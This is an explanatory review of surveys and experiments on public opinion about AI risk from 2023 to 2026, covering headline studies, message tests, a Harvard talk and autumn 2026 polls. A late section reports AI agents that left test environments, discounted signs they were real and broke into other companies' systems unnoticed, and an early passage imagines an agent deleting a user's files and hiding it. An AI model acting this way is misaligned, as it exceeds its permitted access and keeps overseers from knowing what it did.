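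How people use AI may matter more than how much they use it. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared users of ChatGPT with users of Replika, a chatbot that people often treat as a friend or partner. Among Replika users, 27.7% thought AI was already sentient, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users. Replika users were also less cautious, even though films usually show trouble starting when a machine becomes conscious. Perhaps talking to a friendly character makes a conscious machine seem harmless, or perhaps people who find the idea frightening avoid Replika.

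In a general survey of about 1,200 Americans, reported in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), 37% were very or extremely concerned about robots becoming sentient, while 24% were at most a little concerned. Perhaps few people will ever use AI the way the Replika group does. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports a survey of 4,076 ChatGPT users. The heaviest users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

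None of these studies can separate the effects of using AI from people's reasons for using it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own data, which came from new participants every month, and recommend following the same people over time. That would show whether views change after someone starts using AI, but not whether use caused the change, because an alarming news story or a new job might come in the same month.

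A better test would be an experiment in which researchers give a random half of a group of non-users a free AI agent for six months and offer it to the other half afterwards. Both halves would see the same news, so a difference between them would have to come from the agent. Researchers would need to ask both halves how much they trust the agent, how likely they think people are to lose control of AI, and how likely they think criminals are to misuse it. If only trust changed, using the agent would have affected people's view of the product but not their view of the warnings. A third group with an ordinary chatbot could show whether watching AI act as well as talk makes a difference.

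Such an experiment would have two weaknesses. Adults who still do not use AI are an unusual group, and some of them avoid it because of the warnings. Researchers could instead pay regular users to stop for a few months, but they would still remember what AI can do. The result would also depend on which mistakes the AI happened to make. An agent that books the wrong hotel might make a catastrophe seem far-fetched, while one that deletes a user's files and hides it might make one seem more likely.

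## Experiments on what warnings do to their audiences, 2023 to early 2026

Within weeks of the May 2023 extinction statement, critics objected that such warnings do harm by drawing attention away from the damage AI already causes. Some campaigners who believed the warnings worried instead that talk of extinction does not move anyone to act. Between 2023 and early 2026, researchers examined both ideas by giving people headlines, articles, slogans or a live talk and recording their reactions.

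### The claim that talk of extinction is a distraction

Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argues that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argues that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* cites data centres' water and energy use, and argues that a focus on "long-term imagined risks does a disservice" to people whom AI affects today. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender complained that too much AI research comes from company laboratories or industry-funded academics, and that policy needs a sounder basis.

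Most of these critics also doubt that the danger is real, but that is a separate question from whether warnings about it distract people.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the distraction argument into two claims and questions both. The first is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as hype and a prominent role for technology executives. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment in AI and the worry about extinction, in which case the worry did not cause the investment. The paper accepts that warnings could distract if they were very abstract, concerned only systems that do not exist yet and explicitly played down current harms. The 22-word extinction statement was abstract, but it did not play down current harms.

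### Three experiments with headlines

If warnings distract individuals, people who have just read about extinction should care less about bias, false information or lost jobs than people who have not. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments in February, May and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

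The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers took real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in subject but not in tone or politics.

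Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, a single question covered both how capable AI was of causing each outcome and how likely it was to do so, so the answers mixed capability with likelihood. In the second, participants instead judged how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they answered all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average answers.

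| What people judged | Experiment | Scale | Change | Still clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
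| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just missed |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction in the last column is needed because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look convincing by chance.

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not fall, and in the first experiment it rose slightly. One result favours the critics, since people in the second experiment who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. This drop was probably due to chance, because the third experiment did not repeat it, although it was larger and had everyone rate every statement instead of one from each category.

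In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two as about equal. This is odd, because it is hard to argue that biased software or lost jobs would matter as much as extinction. Perhaps people gave a low impact rating to anything they did not expect to happen. Whatever the reason, these ratings are a poor guide to how people would compare the two dangers if they took both literally.

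Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. That is a fair summary for individuals who have just read five headlines, but nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the next day, and years of coverage might work differently. Participants can also rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time.

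### Do warnings distract governments and funders?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the headline experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. These institutional effects were the critics' main concern. The paper cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

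Politicians discussed existential risk in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023, according to *Big bang, low bar*. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four sessions on risks dealt with catastrophic dangers or subjects close to them. But the Biden administration's executive order on AI, announced a few days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Funding for work on present harms continued too. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021.

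These examples make it unlikely that the warnings drastically diverted attention in 2023. They do not rule out a smaller diversion, because nobody knows what the executive order would have contained, or how large the grants would have been, without the warnings.

### Longer articles have larger effects

An experiment published in 2025 tested mock news articles of a little over 400 words on about 3,000 Americans in May 2024. One group read "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which promised better diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and lessons tailored to each pupil. Another read an article on the same subjects that emphasised the risks, including serious errors, surveillance and pupils who no longer learn to write. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

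On seven-point scales, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points, while the article about benefits raised them by half as much. The article about risks also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article about benefits increased support for development by 0.24 points but did not reduce support for regulation.

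The risk article also weakened people's belief that science solves more problems than it creates, by 0.22 points. Expert warnings rely on public trust in scientists, so a warning that reduced this trust could make later warnings less persuasive.

Two features of the design probably made the effects look larger. The questions covered the same subjects as the articles, so readers had just seen an argument about each thing they had to judge. The survey also ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no such test. The two reading groups ended with 829 and 877 people and the control group with 1,330. If the groups started out equal, about a third of the readers dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually attentive.

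The experiment shows that a news article can change opinions of AI, at least for a few minutes. It is less informative about expert warnings because the risk article focused on harms in daily life, not extinction.

### Jobs, children and a contest between slogans

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied what gets people to sign a petition rather than what changes their opinions. They work in advocacy, two at the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to press for responsible AI, and the others at the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They believe that AI could cause human extinction and want laws to prevent it, so they had no motive to downplay the danger. However, they had an interest in showing that a different kind of campaign would work better.

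Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) uses the foundation's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland as a guide to which groups are closest to taking civic action. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity.

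Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as part of what makes modern life insecure, not as a separate problem. Poorer people and women were more worried than others. A Swedish follow-up in June 2026 by the think tank Futurion (2026) found an even gloomier public, which expected AI to worsen crime and war as well as unemployment and disinformation. By then AI was also rising among people's priorities. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, reported by GZERO Media (2026), just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

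In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would make people most likely to act, for example by contacting a politician. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Using best-worst scaling (also known as MaxDiff), the researchers showed each participant four randomly chosen messages. The participant picked the strongest and the weakest, then repeated this 15 times with new sets.

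Suppose ten people see the same four messages. The simplest score for a message is the number of times people chose it as strongest, minus the number of times they chose it as weakest, divided by the number of times they saw it. The figures in this table are invented.

| Message about | Strongest | Weakest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 0 | (3 − 0) ÷ 10 = 0.3 |
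| Weapons | 1 | 4 | (1 − 4) ÷ 10 = −0.3 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5) ÷ 10 = −0.4 |

On an ordinary rating scale, many people would call all four messages important. MaxDiff makes them choose, which gives a clearer ranking, but the scores are only relative and always add up to zero. Extinction would score −0.4 and jobs 0.4 whether all ten people or none of them would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages.

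In the real test, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. The three messages about children did about equally well, but the result for mental health depended heavily on one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have scored about zero instead of well below zero. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can lower a theme's ranking, and the messages about existential risk may also have been weak.

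According to the paper's summary, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which few people have any experience of, did better than those about inequality, so the ranking did not simply depend on whether harms were present or future. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weapons result to worries about global security at the time.

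A political movement may not form around jobs, even though they ranked first in the message test. People in the focus groups cared a lot about their work but seldom connected it with politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Nobody in the message test had to sign or send anything, so the ranking shows only which messages people thought would move them.

### Three explanations for the last place

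Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why talk of extinction fails to mobilise people. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence from experiments on AI and are extrapolating from research on other subjects.

The first reason is that people avoid thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, which dates from the 1980s, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by dismissing the reminder and holding more firmly to what they already believe. If the theory is right, a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would attract attention and then lose it.

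The headline experiments do not fit this theory well, because people who read about extinction became more willing to believe that AI could cause it. Trippenbach and colleagues' evidence for the appeal of everyday harms also counts against it. In August 2025, news reports described how Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. Internet searches for "AI suicide" then jumped as people looked for news about his death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing at the same time. A defender of the theory could reply that somebody else's death is easier to think about than one's own, but would then have to explain why the weapons messages did moderately well.

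The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. If someone puts one grain of wheat on the first square of a chessboard and doubles the number on each following square, the eighth square holds 128 grains and the last holds more than nine quintillion. Most people guess far too low. They might make the same mistake about AI that helps build better AI, and so find a forecast of very rapid progress unrealistic.

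This bias could explain why about a fifth of the Americans who rejected the extinction statement said that AI was not a threat yet. But it also affects highly educated people who know about it, so it should have kept many AI researchers from worrying too. In Germany, the public thought it fairly likely that people would lose control of AI within ten years, but the academics did not. People can also react to a one-sentence slogan without working out a growth curve.

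The third reason is that extinction has no link to people's own lives. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves, and Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people also engage with it more. People have seen nothing like a takeover by superintelligent machines except in films.

Some of their own results contradict this. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, though many of them must be retired and have grown children. Among people without children, the messages about children came second. The World Guardians, one of the two groups the researchers consider easiest to mobilise, mostly feel safe in their own jobs and worry about future generations. In a Clearer Thinking survey of 403 people in October 2025, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives,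 while only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. Such people may still do less about a danger to society than about one to themselves, but they do not ignore it.

The messages that worked may also all have been easy to picture. Even people without a job or a teenager can imagine a clerk losing a job or a teenager who talks only to a chatbot. These dangers already have a concrete image, or objectification, while extinction by AI has only the Terminator, which many people regard as entertainment.

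### What *The Day After* suggests

One well-known warning about mass death did reach the public. *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film, shows a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among the films that raised the importance of an issue, and explain in a footnote that it does not refute their argument because nuclear war was not remote in 1983. They say that two cities had been destroyed, every schoolchild had seen the pictures, and many millions of people remembered the bombing of Europe and Asia in the Second World War.

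The reply is partly reasonable, since AI has caused nothing comparable to Hiroshima. But most of the film's first viewers were Americans whose own cities had never been bombed, and anyone under 38 had been born after the war. If photographs in a schoolbook are enough to make a danger feel relevant, then people don't need to have experienced it, only to have seen a picture of it that they accept as real.

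The footnote also defends only the third explanation. A film about the deaths of millions should have triggered people's defences against thoughts of death more strongly than any slogan, and memories of the war would have strengthened that reaction. The film's success is therefore good evidence against the idea that people generally cannot engage with warnings of mass death.

Later tests suggest that a warning about catastrophe can work if it comes after something more familiar. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their moment-to-moment reactions. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the message that worked with men and women on both sides started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to a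 recent incident involving an AI model, and finished with future catastrophes. Because these were focus groups, they show that the order can work but don't measure how much it adds.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope for a similar progression in politics, with public anger about chatbots and suicide leading to compulsory safety testing, independent audits and whistleblower protection, which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that the anger could instead lead only to an age limit for chatbots, which would do nothing about loss of control.

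### Believing a warning without acting on it

People may fail to act on a warning because they do not understand it, do not believe it, think other things matter more or see nothing useful to do. The message test does not show which reason applies, but other evidence suggests that disbelief is not the main one. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls are concerned about loss of control. The objectors Rethink Priorities surveyed most often cited other priorities, which is compatible with believing in the danger.

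Short arguments do little to change beliefs about AI risk in either direction. In 2024, AI Impacts ran four small polls asking a total of about 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each person then read one argument for the danger and answered again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports that in the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them.

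The argument that experts are worried was the least effective, which is a problem for a strategy of collecting famous signatures. This may be because, as a reader of the results pointed out, the text put the experts' estimate at around 5%, while participants had started with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. Many of them therefore learned that experts were less worried than they were. The most effective arguments were about ordinary human activity getting out of control, such as people using very destructive tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent or a second species came next.

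The participants also rated how compelling each argument was, and these ratings had little to do with changes in belief. One person gave an argument four out of five and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero. AI Impacts included a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people rated it the third most compelling. The pollsters call their work "small and scrappy", but the result is a reason not to assume that the strongest slogan in a MaxDiff test is the one people believe most.

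A concrete story may persuade people better than an abstract argument. In a pilot study that Noah Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, people spent three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence based on an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it but can't tell honest candidates from schemers. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. But people are not good at judging how much an article has changed their views, and some will say it did because they think that answer is expected.

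### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that systems trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. Questions from the audience followed. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded, choosing from seven bands such as 20 to 40%.

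*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher band, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same band. The effect depended on how much people said they already knew about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

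| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers' result is striking, but 60% of 15 is only nine people. The fall among the experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

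The audience was also not typical. People who spend an evening at a talk about a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are already willing to take the idea seriously. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the extinction statement, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. Sceptical listeners might have changed their views less, or in the other direction. The 40 people who answered only the first survey are missing from the comparison, and some may have left because the talk did not persuade them.

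A control group would have shown how many people change bands just because they answer the same question twice. Random movement would probably go both ways, though, so it does not easily explain why 29 people went up and only six went down. Social pressure is a more serious problem, because people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour can tell what answer would please him, even in an anonymous survey. Soares is also a co-author of the study.

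The comparison between newcomers and experts is less reliable because the organisers asked about earlier familiarity only after the event. People who learned a lot from the talk might well have decided that they had known only "a little" before, while those who heard nothing new would say they had known a great deal. The table could then show a strong link between inexperience and persuasion even if the talk had persuaded people equally at every level of knowledge.

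Confidence rose along with the estimates, most among newcomers, much as it did in the Austrian discussions of synthetic biology. Unlike the Austrians, the Harvard audience also became more worried on average, perhaps because it was listening to a persuasive advocate.

The event does show that an explicit warning of extinction does not necessarily drive listeners away. People who knew little about the subject beforehand listened for an hour, and none of the 15 was less worried afterward. It is not known whether any of them later wrote to a politician.

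### Resignation instead of denial

Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026), in *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, expected people to deny the risks of AI because they like its benefits. The researchers interviewed 13 people from fields such as finance, technology and public administration. Each person read one of three imaginary scenarios, in which an algorithm discriminated against people, an AI system exposed sensitive data, or an AI meant to relieve an energy shortage caused a blackout. The participants later saw a newspaper headline on the same subject. They rated eight statements about AI from 1 to 10 at the start, after the scenario and after the headline.

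| Statement | At the start | After the scenario | After the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my well-being | 4.67 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| AI is good for humanity | 4.67 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| AI presents significant risks to privacy | 7.92 | 8.75 | 8.83 |
| Companies need stricter regulation | 8.25 | 9.42 | 9.33 |

Most participants already saw large risks to privacy and wanted stricter rules, so they had not been in denial. In the interviews, they described manipulation, lost jobs and harm to the environment as things that would happen whatever anyone did. "Why expend the effort?" one asked. Meier and colleagues call this "reluctant acceptance". They suggest that people keep an emotional distance from the risks and come to treat them as a normal part of life. This differs from normalisation in the theory of collective symbolic coping, which does not require people to feel helpless.

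The study is too small to show how common this attitude is. The averages in the table also match 12 sets of answers, not 13. Every scenario was negative and there was no control group, so the changes in ratings may partly reflect what participants thought the interviewers wanted. None of the scenarios involved extinction or a system that resists being switched off.

The interviews are more useful than the ratings because they describe people who believe in a danger and still do nothing. Similar fatalism appeared in the pre-ChatGPT British survey and among residents of earthquake zones. If this fatalism is common, more proof of the danger will not be enough to make people act. They would also need a reason to think acting could make a difference, which neither the extinction headlines nor the arguments in the AI Impacts polls were designed to give them.

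## Rogue AI agents, insiders' warnings and the polls of autumn 2026

Before 2026, people who heard that AI might escape human control had no real case to compare with the warning. That summer, several companies admitted that AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. In September, staff and then heads of AI companies warned that development was moving dangerously fast, and pollsters began asking the public about it within days. Most of their questions were new, so the answers are more useful for learning what people thought that autumn than for measuring how far their opinions had changed.

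### From the break-ins to calls for a slowdown

In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. *Politico*, a report on one of the later polls in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, identifies the other company as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers.

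Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide anything. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported.

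News stories called the agents "rogue" or said they were "running amok". "Rogue" usually describes a person who knowingly breaks the rules, such as a rogue trader, so the word encourages readers to see the agents as disobedient employees. In Anthropic's account, the agents were more like an overzealous assistant who carries on with a job without considering whether it now involves burglary.

Early in September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit because he feared that AI could be on a path to wiping out humanity. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, repeated the warning and put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development in a blog post, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), an article on a conservative American news site. Kommersant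 adds that Altman ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns.

Politicians responded quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, proposed a ban on superintelligence, but President Trump rejected it because he wanted America to lead the AI race. On 15 September, Sanders headlined a forum in Washington with Steve Bannon, a hard-right former adviser to Trump, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, supported the calls for a pause. At the end of the month, Trump announced that six leading companies had agreed to voluntary safety principles. These included working with independent auditors but set no penalty for companies that ignored them.

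### What the pollsters asked

Americans wanted more control over AI but did not want to abandon it. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the country had to compete with China and expected medical breakthroughs. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in the Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

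The table covers the main American questions about danger and speed.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Who answered | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people, and whether people will use them to harm others | Most worried about each, and more about people using AI |
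| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 adults | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worried that they had not |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults | Whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 30 September–5 October | Registered voters | Whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% said it could |
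| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that more than half of the adults Politico polled in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The share was close to two thirds everywhere except Spain and Germany. Support for pausing development ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain.

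Some outlets misreported these results. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, which gives the six-country sample as 12,407, seems to have mistaken the shares who supported a pause for the shares who saw a danger. It reported that 47.7% of Americans were worried about the risk, when 63% saw at least a moderate one. Other outlets exaggerated the result. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) presented the same answers as terror, but the question was about the size of a risk, and someone can call a risk moderate without being frightened. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), was accurate.

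### Why the percentages range from 27 to 73

The share of Americans who expected or feared a catastrophe ranged from about a quarter to about three quarters, depending on the poll. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed from 29 May to 3 June thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. In September, 37% told Politico that the risk of destruction was significant or almost certain, and the figure rises to 63% with those who called it "moderate". In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were concerned.

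These answers are compatible. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% would not call it likely but might well call it a moderate risk. The same person would probably be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, since that wording requires only a possibility. Politico's headline figure also depended on the 26% who chose the middle answer, "moderate". Another 15% chose a very small risk, and 7% chose no risk. People who are unsure often pick a middle option, so some of the 26% may have meant little more than that they could not rule the risk out.

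Questions about concern are also ambiguous. YouGov has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that people may or may not consider how likely they think this is when they answer. A person who thinks extinction very unlikely could say "not concerned" for that reason, or "very concerned" because it would be terrible. In Britain, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) avoided this problem on 10 September by asking whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". However, people can differ on what counts as realistic, since one person might apply the word to a 1% chance and another only to a 50% chance.

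All these questions also mentioned the danger, so they do not show how often people think about it unprompted. In Jain's survey, only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI.

### What repeated questions show

A 27% result in a June poll and a 63% result in a September poll cannot show whether opinion changed, because the questions differed. Pollsters can show a trend only by asking similar people the same question in a similar way.

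| Pollster and repeated question | Share agreeing, by date |
|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Annenberg: AI's impact on the country over ten years will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |
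| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | About 62% (August 2025), 62% (October 2026) |

Concern was already high in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. YouGov asked 20,810 adults that April, and its *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found almost the same level in November. A year later, concern had fallen by several points, according to MarketingProfs. It rose again after March 2025, as YouGov reported that year. Gallup (2026) found a similar fall and recovery, so part of the apparent new alarm was a return to 2023 levels. Adults aged 18 to 29 were an exception, as the share who saw more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

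In Quinnipiac's polls, the share answering "more harm" rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). That increase came before the break-ins and resignations, and the share barely changed between March and September. The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos figure from August to September could easily be chance if both samples had about 1,300 people.

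The repeated questions therefore show no sudden jump in the autumn, but they could have missed one. Quinnipiac asked about daily life, and a person can expect AI to be useful every day and still fear that it will one day escape control. The Reuters/Ipsos question about humankind's future is more relevant, but Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* compares results 14 months apart. Agreement could have risen in September and fallen back by 5 October, though the simpler explanation is that it hardly moved. The question was also only whether AI could get out of control, so people who already agreed in 2025 could not show that they had become more worried.

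How readily people think of AI risk may have changed more than what they believe about it. In the Existential Risk Observatory's small surveys, the share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of human extinction was ten percentage points higher in 2026 than in December 2025, though some of the rise may have come before the summer.

In early October, large majorities still wanted AI under human control and thought it was developing too fast. But the company heads had spoken only about three weeks earlier, and AI was still in the headlines because of the coming midterm elections, so these polls cannot show how people would feel once news coverage declined.

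### Do liberals and conservatives disagree?

Two polls from September found little difference between political camps, but YouGov found that a wide gap had opened since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. By contrast, CBS News reported that views did not closely follow partisanship, and The Blaze wrote that the left and the right were closer than readers would think.

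The Blaze based this on the individual answers in Politico's poll, which grouped people by their 2024 presidential vote. Adding up the answers makes the difference clearer.

| Answer | Right | Left | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| The risk is at least significant | 34% | 43% | 9 |
| The risk is at least moderate | 61% | 72% | 11 |
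| Pause AI development | 44% | 58% | 14 |

The same share of each side considered destruction almost certain, but the sides were 11 points apart on whether there was at least a moderate risk. Politico's poll and YouGov's trend therefore conflict less than the headlines did. Both found more concern on the left, but also a great deal on the right.

The way pollsters group people explains some of the remaining difference. YouGov compared liberals with conservatives and left out moderates, while comparisons by vote or party include them. In an invented example, 60% of Democrats are liberal and 40% moderate, 75% of Republicans are conservative and 25% moderate, and 52% of moderates in both parties are concerned. Combined with YouGov's real figures for liberals and conservatives, these shares give 57% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans concerned, so a 17-point gap between ideologies becomes an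 11-point gap between parties.

The size of the partisan gap also depends on how the question is worded. In a poll from 18 to 21 September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious". YouGov also carried out the CBS News poll, which found no large gap and ended the day this one began, so neither the pollster nor the date can explain the difference. But the CBS News analysis was about whether people worried at all, while the larger gap appeared in the strongest answer to a question about AI's risks in general. Many Republicans seem to see a danger but not consider it "very serious".

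Politico asked its question only once, so its poll cannot show whether the left and the right were closer in 2023, and it cannot contradict YouGov's trend. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction was the same among conservatives in 2026 as in 2023, but it rose by 19 points among liberals.

### Four explanations for the concern

One explanation is that the break-ins gave people their first real example. Nobody died, but the break-ins had what Slovic called signal value because they showed that agents could do harm their makers had not intended or even noticed. But answers to Quinnipiac's harm-or-good question did not change between March and September, although the break-ins happened in that period. The hacking of a company is also hard to picture, and the break-ins directly affected few readers.

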